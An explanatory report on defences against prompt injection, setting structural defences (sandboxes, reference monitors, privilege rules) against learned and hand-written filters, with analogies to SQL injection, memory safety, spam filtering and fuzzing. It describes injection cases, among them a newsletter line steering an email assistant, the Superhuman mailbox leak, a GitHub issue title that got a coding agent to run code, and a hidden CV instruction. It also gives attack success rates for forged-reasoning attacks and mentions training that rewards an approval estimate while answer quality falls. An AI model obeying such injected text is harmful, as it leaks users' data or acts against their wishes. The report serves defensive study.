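# General and hand-crafted defences against prompt injection

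## What prompt injection is, and two meanings of "general"

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting what comes next. The attacker puts instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them although neither its user nor its developer gave them. The software developer Simon Willison proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). A day earlier, Riley Goodside had shown that a sentence inside a passage meant for translation could make OpenAI's GPT-3 abandon the translation and write something else. Developers were already building products that added a user's text to the end of a fixed prompt, so all of those products were open to the same attack. The name echoes SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs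 as a database command.

Prompt injection does little damage when a model can only answer questions. It does more with agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools to send email, open pages or run code. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) notes that malicious text can make a web agent take unintended actions or expose private information, where earlier it could only bias an answer. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from GitHub, the code-hosting site, in which an attacker opened an issue with a specially worded title. A coding agent read the title and ran the attacker's code.

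### One sequence of tokens

Suppose a developer has built an email assistant and given the model standing instructions (be brief, be polite) and two tools, one that reads the inbox and one that sends mail. A user asks for a summary of the morning's messages. The model calls the reading tool, and the software around it fetches three emails. In the first, a colleague moves a meeting. In the second, a dentist confirms an appointment. The third is a stranger's newsletter about baking, which ends with a request that any program reading it finish its summary by recommending a particular bakery.

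The model now has to write the summary from one long list of numbers. Software cuts the text into tokens, short pieces that each have a number, and joins them into a single sequence. OpenAI's public format guide describes the exact scheme for its gpt-oss models. Each message begins with a special marker token and a header that names a role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. A second marker separates the header from the content, and a third ends the message. The result of a tool call is formatted the same way, with the tool's name as its role. In the inbox example, the developer's instructions come first, then the user's request, the model's call to the reading tool, and the three emails, including the bakery line. The model computes a likely next token from the whole sequence, appends it, and repeats.

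OpenAI's guide also ranks the roles for cases where instructions conflict, from highest priority to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. The newsletter therefore has less authority than anything else in the sequence. But training gives the model only a tendency to follow this order. No code compares the roles and removes instructions that lack authority, and the same computation processes both the developer's words and the stranger's.

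As Chen and colleagues point out, a well-written formatting library ensures that text inside one message cannot break out of it or change its role. If the baker types something that looks like a marker, the library will not turn it into a real one, so the newsletter carries the correct label. The weakness is in what the model does with that label. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says that inside the model there is no "data" and no "instruction", only a next token. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering that creates no hard security boundary.

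*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) provides direct evidence of how weak the labels are. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell trained small classifiers, called probes, to identify from a model's internal activations which role it assigns to each token. The training data was the same web text wrapped in each of the five role labels, so the probes could learn only the effect of the label. They then relabelled a whole short conversation about gardening as user text. Style overrode the label in passages written like the model's private reasoning, which the probes rated 85% likely to be the model's own reasoning and 2% likely to be user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attack success rose from 2% where the probes measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

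*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) complicates this a little. A probe could still tell instructions from data after the content and format changed, so some role information survives inside the model. Finding a change to the model's internal state that altered its next action was a separate problem, and such changes worked only at particular layers and positions. The two results are compatible, because a model may hold some record of where a sentence came from and still act on the sentence.

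The model may leave the bakery line out of the summary, report that the newsletter contains an odd request, or end the summary by recommending the bakery. The attack succeeds only in the last case. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) emphasises the difference between the presence of an injection and its success, because detecting injected text does not show that the text controls the response.

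An advertisement for a bakery does little harm, but the assistant can also send mail, so the same line could have asked it to forward the dentist's message to a stranger. Willison's running log on his website, *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, records a real case from January 2026, in which a user of the email product Superhuman asked for a summary of recent mail and one untrusted message led the assistant to submit the contents of dozens of others to an attacker's online form. Superhuman issued a fix. Mascellino (2026) reported on 7 October, in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as their human readers.

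### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The newsletter is a case of indirect prompt injection, in which the attack arrives through content that the system fetches. The attacker never interacts with the assistant directly, and the user is the victim. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) was an early investigation of such attacks and demonstrated them on the authors' own test applications and on Microsoft's Bing Chat. In direct prompt injection the user is the attacker, for example someone who types a message meant to make the email assistant ignore its developer's instructions and reveal them. A jailbreak tries to overcome the model's own training to refuse harmful requests, for example by presenting a request for dangerous advice as fiction. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper on automated attacks, makes these distinctions.

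Not everyone separates prompt injection from jailbreaking in the same way. Willison (2024) complained that people say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. By his definition, reproduced in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if the prompt combines a developer's trusted text with someone else's untrusted text. The US standards agency NIST had put jailbreaking under direct prompt injection in its taxonomy of attacks, which Willison called a misclassification in *51 items tagged “promptinjection”*. This disagreement affects how to read published figures. Ye and colleagues tested one attack design, forged reasoning in the model's own style, in two settings. Their headline success rate of 60% comes from 313 harmful requests typed in by a user, which is closer to jailbreaking. In a separate experiment, which does resemble the inbox example,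 an agent read a hostile web page and the attack succeeded 56% to 70% of the time, depending on the model.

From here on, this report deals mainly with indirect injection. Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that somebody has told the agent which inputs to trust. This is usually easy, since the agent should trust a user's command but not a stranger's email. It becomes hard when the user asks the agent to do whatever the landlord's email requests, because obeying an email is then the task. Chen and colleagues exclude such cases from the problem.

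Some related attacks involve no injected instruction. In August 2026 Willison described one by the security researcher Johann Rehberger against Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent unpacked an archive and ran ordinary code, which silently loaded a malicious file from the archive. A reader objected that the model had never obeyed any hostile text, and Willison agreed, calling it an attack through a confused environment. Training a model to ignore injected instructions would not prevent this kind of attack, but limiting what the agent's programs can access might.

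### How tests count success

The usual measure of an attack is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. In the inbox example, a tester might write 200 inboxes with one hostile email in each and count how often the assistant follows the hostile email's instructions. Testers also measure utility, the share of legitimate tasks the system still completes with the defence in place. Neither number means much alone, because an assistant that refuses to open any email has an ASR of zero but is useless. AgentDojo, a widely used test of tool-using agents, measures both for this reason.

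A real attacker does not stop after one email. ASR@k counts a case as lost if any of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 - p)^k, so the chance that at least one gets through is

ASR@k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.

With p = 1% and k = 100, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 1 - 0.99^100, or 63.4%. That chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt. Chen and colleagues report ASR@800 on AgentDojo, which allows the attacker 800 tries at each task. By the same formula, an attacker with a per-attempt success rate of 0.1% would then succeed in 55% of cases.

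Real attempts are not independent, and the error can run in either direction. An average of 1% might come from a set in which one case in a hundred always falls and the other ninety-nine never do, and then a hundred tries at each case still yield an ASR@100 of 1%. On the other side, attackers learn from failure. Wallace and colleagues gave a model acting as attacker a fixed budget of queries and compared separate, unconnected attempts with a sequence in which it could see each result and revise. For the same budget the sequence had the higher success rate. (They call the share of cases in which at least one attack succeeds simply "ASR", so two papers can use the same three letters for different quantities.)

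The same caution applies to a system with no recorded failures. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to extract a secret from his AI assistant by sending it email, and according to Willison, all of the roughly 6,000 attempts failed. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, this result would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 2,000 such attempts succeed. They were neither, and Willison notes that the result doesn't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail.

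Defences can be evaluated in two ways. A static test uses a fixed list of attacks written without regard to the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack against the particular defence under test, by hand, by automated search or by training another model to do it. The results can differ greatly. Chen and colleagues mention a trained defence with an attack success rate below 10% on static tests that the strongest adaptive attacks break more than 95% of the time.

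### The two meanings of "general"

People who prefer "general" defences to hand-crafted ones may have either of two properties in mind. The first is coverage, which means the defence handles a whole class of attacks because of how it works, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. The second is growth, which means the defence improves as developers add compute (the calculation used to train or run a model), without people having to design something new for each attack. This second sense underlies the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that methods able to exploit more compute overtake methods built on human knowledge. A defence can have either property without the other.

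A keyword filter is general in neither sense. Suppose the email company blocks any message containing a phrase that asks the reader to disregard its instructions. The baker's line contains no such phrase, so the filter lets it through. David C warns against this approach because there are endless ways to reword an attack. A person has to write another rule for each rewording that gets through, since a faster computer only runs the existing list faster.

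A sandbox has coverage but no growth, since more compute does not improve its protection. It is a closed environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach, whatever the program tries to do. If the software that summarises the inbox cannot send anything out, no wording in a newsletter can make it forward the dentist's message. A sandbox with no gaps blocks that class of harmful actions completely. It does not prevent injection itself, since the summary may still recommend the bakery.

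Training a model on generated attacks is the clearest case of growth. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacking model alongside several defending models. They rewarded the attacker for successful injections and the defenders for resisting them while still finishing their original task. People designed the environments and rewards but didn't have to write the individual attacks. The attacker even forged reasoning that a defender treated as its own, an attack design that Ye and colleagues had presented as new.

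Whether such training also gives coverage depends on what the model learns. Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist the line in the newsletter. It can recognise that the line is part of a tool's output and ignore any command there, however phrased, or it can recognise a familiar kind of attack, which fails when the attack looks unfamiliar. They argue that current defences mostly do the second. But their experiments stop at GPT-5, and OpenAI began using precursors of its attacking model with GPT-5.2, so the experiments do not settle what heavier training teaches.

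The last example mixes the categories. Anthropic's Claude has a tool that opens web pages, and an attacker could try to steal private data by having the model put it into a web address. Anthropic wrote a policy for this tool that allowed it to open only the exact addresses that the user had typed or the companion search tool had returned. Like the sandbox, the policy is enforced by ordinary code, so no wording can override it, but its content is hand-written. As Willison reported in July 2026, the tool also accepted links found on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site whose nested links let the model spell out a user's name letter by letter, and Anthropic fixed the flaw by removing the permission to follow such links. The code had enforced the policy correctly, but the policy permitted too many addresses, and people had to find and correct that mistake.

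So a structural defence, which restricts actions in the software around the model, may still depend on as much human foresight as a filter does, and a learned defence may improve every year without ever covering a whole class of harmful actions. Whether general defences work better than hand-crafted ones is therefore two questions. The first is whether restricting a class of harmful actions holds up better against adaptive attackers than writing rules for particular attacks, with an acceptable loss of utility. The second is whether adding compute increases resistance more than putting the same effort into rules and policies that people write.

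## SQL injection and memory errors: what ended whole classes of software flaw

Long before language models existed, engineers had to choose between patching single holes and closing off whole classes of attack. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and a panel of experts studied how to stop a hostile user from reaching files above their clearance. The panel believed that no commercial system of the time could do this, and that trying to achieve it by patching known faults was "futile" (Anderson, 1972, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*).

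The panel's evidence included a large system that testers had recently broken into. Repairing it took more than 250 changes to the operating system and, with testing, 10 to 15 person-years of work. A second attempt to break in then succeeded in less than a person-week. The panel roughly estimated that breaking into an unrepaired system would cost an attacker $3,000, and that repairs costing $500,000 would raise that to $8,000. Defenders also could not learn from testing when to stop, because a failed break-in may only mean that the testers weren't good enough. Likewise, the 6,000 failed emails to Irarrázaval's assistant may only mean that the senders weren't good enough.

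### Checking every access

The panel proposed building systems around a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of authorised uses. The list can be pictured as a table with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and the permitted operations in each cell. A clerk's program might have only "read" in its cell for the payroll file. If the program tries to write to that file, the monitor blocks the attempt, whatever caused it.

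Anderson set three requirements for the monitor: no program may be able to tamper with it, it must run on every access, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. GCOS III, an operating system of the period, failed them. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that check while most of the operating system ran on the user's behalf. The operating system also had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to check in full.

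Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder turned this kind of experience into eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Levchenko (2017) reprinted the page in *Principles* for students of computer security more than forty years later. One principle, complete mediation, requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorised. Another, least privilege, gives every program and user only the rights that the job requires, which limits the damage when something goes wrong.

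Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted systems to refuse access unless a rule permits it, because mistakes are then easier to notice. A mistake in a rule that grants access usually locks out a legitimate user, who complains, while a mistake in a rule that forbids access lets someone in, perhaps unnoticed. All blocklists carry this second risk, and it is a large part of what is wrong with them.

None of this made secure systems easy to build. The Air Force panel, which was arguing for a research programme, estimated that a complete redesign would cost more than $10 million per type of system and would keep attackers out. But in 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder reported that nobody yet had a complete method for building large general-purpose systems without flaws. The successes came later and in narrower areas.

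### A quotation mark in a database query

Suppose a bank's website asks for a customer's name and looks up the balance. The developer writes a query in SQL, the language that most databases use, and pastes the name into it:

`SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = 'Lee'`

This works until a customer called O'Brien comes along:

`SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = 'O'Brien'`

The database treats the apostrophe in O'Brien as the end of the name and tries to read the rest as part of the command, so the query fails. An attacker can exploit this by typing a quotation mark followed by a condition that is true of every row, which makes the page list everybody's balance. In bad cases, one such field lets an attacker alter the whole database or run code on its server, as David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) points out.

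Many developers first tried escaping, which means rewriting special characters so that the database treats them as ordinary text. In SQL this usually means doubling the apostrophe, so O'Brien becomes `'O''Brien'`. But developers have to remember to do this everywhere that outside text enters a query, and a large site may have thousands of such places. The right method also varies. If a query compares an account number, the value has no quotation marks around it, so an attacker can add SQL without typing any, and doubling them achieves nothing. And a name that was escaped correctly when it was saved may cause trouble months later, when another part of the site reads it back and pastes it into a new query.

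Blocklists did worse. A filter that rejects input containing SQL keywords will reject the address of a customer who lives on Union Street. It will also miss an attacker who writes a keyword in a form that the database accepts but the filter's author did not anticipate.

Prepared statements fixed the problem. The developer sends the database a query with a placeholder where the value will go:

`SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = ?`

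The database parses this text and determines that the query will look in one table, compare one column with one value, and return the balance. It receives the name separately afterwards, when the name can no longer change the command, so it compares the whole string, including any apostrophes, with the names in the table. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes the database as treating query and data as two distinct pieces of text. O'Brien's name therefore returns her balance, and the attacker's input returns a message that no customer has that name.

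A placeholder can only stand for a value. A column name is part of the query's structure, so if a site lets visitors choose which column to sort by, a developer who pastes in their choice unchecked makes injection possible again. The usual remedy is a short list of permitted columns. Developers still have to write that list by hand, but it has perhaps five entries, all known in advance, whereas nobody can list every string an attacker might type.

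According to David C, SQL injection appeared in the 1990s, peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. Prepared statements, also called parameterised queries, existed for much of that period, but many developers kept pasting strings together. Unmitigated Risk's *Talent Isn't a Security Strategy*, by a security engineer who worked on early versions of Internet Explorer, argues that training every developer to be careful was never going to work, and credits parameterised queries, safe libraries and automated scanning with the improvement. Both accounts agree that the safe method had to become the normal one, but neither gives figures, so it is hard to say how much each measure contributed.

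### Web pages that run a visitor's text

Cross-site scripting is a similar mistake, with a browser in place of the database. When a site shows its visitors' comments, a browser reads the whole page as HTML, in which angle brackets mark commands. If a comment contains the right markup, every later visitor's browser runs the commenter's program as though the site had supplied it.

Developers tried to clean the comments by hand, typically by deleting the tags that introduce a script. But browsers will run scripts from many other places, including the attributes of an image and the address of a link. Whether text is dangerous depends on where it ends up. Replacing angle brackets and ampersands with harmless codes is enough in the body of a page, but a link's address can tell the browser to run a script without using any angle brackets, so the replacement leaves it unchanged.

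Modern template systems, which assemble web pages from a fixed layout and variable text, make this decision for the developer. By default, the better ones parse the layout to work out whether each gap lies in ordinary text, an attribute, a link or a script, then apply the encoding that suits that position. A developer who wants unencoded text has to request it explicitly, and reviewers can search the code for those requests.

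Escaping is a complete defence only when the data never needs to contain commands. Some sites let visitors use bold type, lists and links in their comments, so they can't escape all the markup. Somebody then has to decide which tags to permit, while browsers keep changing.

### Memory errors

A program written in C that expects a name of up to 16 characters may set aside 16 bytes for it. If the programmer forgot to check the length and 40 characters arrive, the program copies all 40, and the last 24 overwrite whatever comes next in memory. That can include the return address, a number that determines which code runs next. An attacker who chooses those 24 bytes well can take control of the program. David C groups these buffer overflows with SQL injection and cross-site scripting as cases where a system treats data as instructions.

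For years the main response to memory errors was to make them harder to exploit. A stack canary is a secret value that the compiler places between the program's data and the return address. The program checks the canary before using the address, and stops if it has changed. An attacker can get past this check by reading the canary first, or by overwriting something useful without touching it. Address randomisation loads the program at a different place on each run, so that the attacker doesn't know which address to use, but a single leaked address may reveal the layout. Non-executable memory stops the processor from running anything stored as data. Attackers responded by chaining together fragments of the program's own code.

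Unlike a keyword filter, these defences apply automatically to every program, without anyone writing a rule for each attack. But none of them removes the original mistake. In *Rust in Android*, Google engineer Vander Stoep (2025) writes that the company's older mixture of code analysis, run-time protections, sandboxing and patching considerably reduced performance, took a lot of developers' time and still gave too little assurance.

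A memory-safe language prevents these memory errors. Rust, which Google chose for the low-level parts of Android, keeps track of the length of each block of memory and stops the program if it tries to write past the end. The compiler also rejects code that could use a piece of memory after giving it back. A programmer can still forget to check the length of a name, but a name that is too long then crashes the program, which is a nuisance but much less useful to an attacker.

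Google's figures are the best evidence that this works on a large scale. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019, and The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%* gives fewer than 50 for 2024. The number fell every year, according to ThreatDown. Memory errors fell from 76% to 24% of all Android vulnerabilities over the same period, and Vander Stoep reports that they fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

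The counts are more informative than the shares, because a share also falls when people find more flaws of other kinds, as seems to have happened here. If the counts and percentages describe the same set of reports, other vulnerabilities numbered about 70 in 2019 and may have been as many as 158 in 2024. The change of language removed most of one class of flaw but didn't address the others.

Vander Stoep also reports that Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Its historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. An estimate based on one flaw is imprecise, and people have had less time to search the Rust code. But even if there were ten such flaws, the rate would be 2 per million lines, 500 times lower than for C and C++.

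### Old code, unsafe code and stopgaps

Google used Rust mainly for new Android code, which works alongside the existing C++, instead of rewriting the whole system. It relied on flaws in old code becoming rarer as people find and fix them. This made the change practical but left a great deal of old code in place. BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade* describes the modem in Google's own phones, whose software includes tens of megabytes of compiled C and C++. Google's security researchers had shown that they could run their own code on Pixel modems over the internet. In April 2026, Google announced that it had replaced one component of the Pixel 10's modem software with a Rust version. That component reads responses from DNS, the internet's address directory.

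Rust also lets programmers mark a block of code "unsafe" and take responsibility for it themselves, because an operating system has to talk to hardware and older libraries that the compiler can't check. About 4% of Android's Rust is in such blocks. The one potential vulnerability was in one of them, a buffer overflow in a library for reading images, and Google caught it before public release. On many phones, an older kind of mitigation would have made it unexploitable anyway. Android's memory allocator, which hands out memory to programs, puts forbidden areas around large blocks of memory, and the overflow would have run into one and crashed the program.

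Web application firewalls serve a similar purpose. They inspect requests to a website and block those that look like known attacks. Suppose a shop runs a commercial package with an SQL injection flaw in its search box, and the vendor needs two weeks to fix it. The shop can't rewrite the package, but it can set its firewall to block any search containing a quotation mark, including legitimate searches for names like O'Brien. A determined attacker may find a way round the rule, but most automated attacks will fail. Red Hat accepts that firewalls can cover holes in applications that nobody can properly harden, and calls them "at best a safety net".

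The shop's rule blocks requests that look harmful, which means guessing at the sender's intent. A prepared statement needs no such guess because it handles O'Brien's name and the attacker's string in exactly the same way. Automatic escaping and Rust's bounds checks don't depend on guessing intent either. In each case a formal language defines what is command and what is data, or where a block of memory ends, and a small piece of ordinary code enforces that boundary by default. These defences therefore cover the whole class of flaw without needing new rules for new attacks.

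These defences also placed unusually little burden on developers once in place. Google found that medium and large changes written in Rust were rolled back about a quarter as often as those in C++, and that Rust code spent about 25% less time in review. Good security does not normally save its users time, and one shouldn't expect every structural defence to do so.

### Whether prompt injection is the same problem

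Unmitigated Risk likens prompt injection to SQL injection, calling it "the same shape of problem aimed at a different interpreter". The NCSC once encouraged the comparison too. ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC* covers an early warning from the agency. By December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, was calling the comparison dangerous because people who know how SQL injection ended may expect prompt injection to end the same way.

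David C argues that the cure for SQL injection relied on a distinction the database already made between instructions and data. The database parses each query according to SQL's grammar, and a prepared statement completes that parsing before the data arrives. A language model has no such grammar for instructions and data, so a developer cannot fix the instructions before admitting the email. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy of this kind.

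The email assistant's developer could imitate a prepared statement by sending the model "Summarise this message: ?" and supplying the newsletter separately. Role labels already do roughly this, and a good formatting library keeps the newsletter inside its slot. But the model still has to interpret the newsletter to summarise it, including the request to recommend a bakery, whereas the database only has to compare O'Brien's name with other names.

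Some researchers are trying to give models a built-in equivalent of the placeholder. Red Hat describes one such method, called ASIDE. A model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and ASIDE applies a fixed rotation to the lists that come from data. The word "forward" then enters the model in one form when the user types it and in another when it appears in a stranger's email. The application decides which text counts as data, much as a developer decides what goes into a placeholder. But a database handles placeholders without any training, while the model needs further training to learn what the rotation means, and that training again produces only a tendency to treat data differently. Red Hat considers the method promising but "not yet perfect".

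David C instead compares prompt injection to a confused deputy, a program with extensive rights that someone with fewer rights tricks into using them on their behalf. The newsletter's author can't read the inbox or send mail, so the attack uses the email assistant's rights to do both. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that an attacker who gets text into its input can use every tool it has.

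David C answers his own pessimism by proposing to put the boundary around the model. Ordinary code can't detect whether the newsletter has influenced the model, but it can detect and block the model's request to send an email. He recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. After opening a stranger's newsletter, the assistant can't send mail from the user's account, because the stranger couldn't. CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, and other restrictions around the model develop this approach much further.

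This is the reference monitor again, with the language model in place of the hostile user. Anderson's requirements apply quite well here. Text in a newsletter can't rewrite the checking code, the software can send every tool call through it, and the code can be short enough for people to read in full. The model itself would fall far short of that last requirement.

One weakness of the comparison is that somebody has to write the list of permissions that a reference monitor enforces. Anthropic's rule about web addresses failed because its list allowed too much. Writing permissions is still better than writing descriptions of attacks, because an assistant has a limited number of tools, while the number of possible emails is unlimited. But the list is still hand-crafted, and writing one for an agent that does many kinds of job may take a lot of work.

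The boundary also restricts legitimate use, which a prepared statement does not. With prepared statements, O'Brien could still use the bank's website, and it worked rather better than before. An assistant that loses permission to send mail as soon as it has read a stranger's message can't answer that message, even when the user wants it to. Designers can soften the rule, for instance by asking the user to approve each reply, but every exception adds another entry to the list of permissions.

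Some attacks, like the bakery recommendation, need no forbidden action. David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications, and an applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The attacker only wants a favourable score, so a monitor has no forbidden action to block. For such uses, David C advises reducing the likelihood and impact of an attack, and not using a language model if the system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

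## Spam filters, fuzzing and image classifiers: when learning beat written rules

The employer has to make the model, or a filter in front of it, harder to fool with attacks like the hidden line in a CV. People can write rules that describe attacks, or collect examples and let a program learn from them. Learning takes more computing and less human thought. People who argue for it usually start from a short essay about the history of AI.

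### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, and by a wide margin. He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers who treat the available computation as fixed can improve a program only by adding knowledge to it, which works over the length of one project. Over a longer period, far more computation becomes available, and programs that can't use it fall behind.

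The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. About twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with self-play, or learning by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, features learned by neural networks replaced hand-designed ones such as edge detectors. Sutton says search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computing power they get.

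*The Sweet Lesson*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends this to AI safety, proposing that safety methods should also improve with compute. One of its examples is deliberative alignment, in which a model reasons about written principles before it answers, so longer reasoning can make the answer safer. The post adds that the method must be safe with unlimited compute. A comment under the post describes a method that can go wrong as it scales. When developers train a model to maximise a learned estimate of human approval, the estimate keeps rising after the real quality of the answers has started to fall. Using a larger model to estimate approval narrows the gap between the two.

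Rojas-Carulla (2025), in *What the AI Past Teaches Us About the Future of AI Security*, applies the same history to prompt injection, though he starts from AlexNet rather than Sutton's essay. This neural network won an image-recognition contest by a large margin in 2012 without hand-coded features. He compares prompt filters and fixed guardrails to the rules engineers once wrote for recognising cats, which failed when the cat was in the dark or wearing a costume. Defenders who block one injection face many rewordings of it, so he wants them to train models that can recognise new attacks. The essay gives no data on how well such models perform, and he wrote it for Lakera, a company that sells learned defences. He may still be right, and older security practice provides some evidence.

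### Spam filters

A spam filter has much the same job as a prompt-injection filter, because both read text from strangers who are trying to get past them. *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) describes how early products searched for suspicious words. Legitimate mail sometimes contains those words, and spammers quickly switched to spellings like "V1agra" and "FREEE Offer".

The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing rules to catch spam. The first ones worked well. Searching for just the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and 1.2% of the legitimate mail. But the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate messages. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes the program he wrote instead, which counted how often each word occurred in about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones. The program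 doubled the counts from legitimate mail to make the filter less likely to block it.

Suppose a word occurs 194 times in the spam and 3 times in the legitimate mail. Doubling the 3 gives 6, so the word's spam probability is 194 / (194 + 6), or 0.97. A word that occurs only in spam gets 0.99, and one that occurs only in legitimate mail gets 0.01. When a new message arrives, the filter takes the 15 words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them. For two words with probabilities p and q, the formula is

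P = pq / (pq + (1 - p)(1 - q)).

For probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99, the formula gives 0.9603 / (0.9603 + 0.0003), or 99.97%. Graham's filter blocked anything above 90%. The formula assumes that words occur independently and that spam is as common as legitimate mail. Neither assumption is true, but the filter worked well.

Once the user had deleted a few messages containing "V1agra" as spam, the filter gave that spelling its own high spam probability, so nobody had to predict it. The new spelling was even better evidence of spam than the correct one, because legitimate senders don't use it.

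Graham (2003), *Better Bayesian Filtering*, describes a spam filter that missed only 4 of the roughly 1,750 spam messages Graham received between 10 December 2002 and 10 January 2003. A similar filter from 1998 caught only 92%. He thought this was partly because it was trained on just 160 spam messages, but that ignoring the headers, the technical lines that record a message's sender and route, mattered more. He also improved his own filter by hand, for example by counting "free" in a subject line separately from "free" in the body. Human knowledge of email therefore still helped, although a rival program called CRM114 filtered spam almost perfectly while treating it as plain text, which fits Sutton's argument better.

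A spammer can also exploit this formula. Adding one word with a probability of 0.01 to the message that scored 99.97% cancels the word with 0.99 and lowers the score to 97%. A second such word lowers it to 25%, and the message gets through. Two of the four spam messages that Graham's filter missed happened to use words common in his own mail. Another contained only neutral text and a link, so its wording didn't identify it as spam.

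Graham's answer to padding was to give each user a separate filter. Spammers could already pay a company to test a message against SpamAssassin, a popular rule-based filter, before sending it. If every user's filter had different probabilities, spammers would have to send real mail to find out what worked. A model that millions of people share lacks this advantage, since an attacker can practise on the same model the victim uses.

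Spam filters also benefited from the economics of spam. Graham put the response rate at 15 per million messages at best, so a filter that forced spammers to tone down their sales pitches could make the business unprofitable even if it missed some messages. Someone who wants to steal one executive's mailbox through an AI assistant may need only one message to work, and it doesn't have to sell anything. Graham's filtering figures come from a single mailbox, and he wrote that spammers had not yet seriously tried to fool statistical filters. These figures are good evidence that learning beats written rules against bulk mail, but weaker evidence about a determined attacker.

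### Fuzzing

Search, the other method Sutton names, has long been used to find security flaws. One example is fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. *Raise or Check?* (2026) reports that in the early 1990s Miller and colleagues fed random strings to 88 programs, and more than 24% of the programs crashed.

Purely random input rarely gets far into a program. Suppose an image viewer first checks that a file begins with four particular bytes. A random file passes this check about once in 4.3 billion attempts, so the fuzzer almost never tests the code behind it. Coverage-guided fuzzing solves this by recording which parts of the program run. The fuzzer starts with a few sample files and makes small random changes to them. If a changed file runs code that no earlier file reached, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further. If the viewer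 checks the four bytes one at a time, each correct byte runs new code, so the fuzzer keeps that file and builds on it. It then needs about 256 guesses per byte, or roughly 1,000 in total, provided it is changing the right bytes. Nobody has to describe the file format, and the fuzzer reaches more code the longer it runs.

Google's free service OSS-Fuzz continuously fuzzes open-source software. It covered 1,320 projects in August 2025 (*Raise or Check?*) and rebuilds each one daily by default. According to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page, the service had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs by May 2025. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) examined about 1.12 million sessions from 878 projects. Detection rates were high soon after a project joined, because many bugs already existed, but the amount of code reached kept growing as fuzzing continued.

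People still have to write fuzz targets, the small programs that pass generated input to a particular part of the software. More machine time does little to test code that no target reaches. The Hacker News (2024) reported on a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that had probably existed for two decades. Google said the existing human-written targets could not have found it. Language models wrote new targets, which reached more than 370,000 further lines of code across 272 C and C++ projects. But running a line once doesn't prove it safe, since it may fail only on particular values.

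Fuzzing finds individual flaws but doesn't eliminate whole classes of flaw. Kilian and Ingram (July 2026) announced in *From Finding to Fixing* that OSS-Fuzz would start supplying AI-written patches for memory-safety flaws in C and C++ projects. Ten years after its launch, the service was still finding the kind of error that Rust prevents. A program that has been fuzzed for a year may contain another such error, and attackers can run fuzzers too.

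Fuzzing has an advantage that would be hard to reproduce for prompt injection. After a crash, a programmer can add the missing length check and remove that particular overflow, whereas training the email assistant on a newsletter that misled it doesn't guarantee that the weakness is gone.

### Image classifiers under attack

AlexNet's successors learned to recognise objects very well, but they were easy to fool on purpose. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. For example, a classifier might label an altered photograph of a horse as a truck, even though it still looks like a horse to a person.

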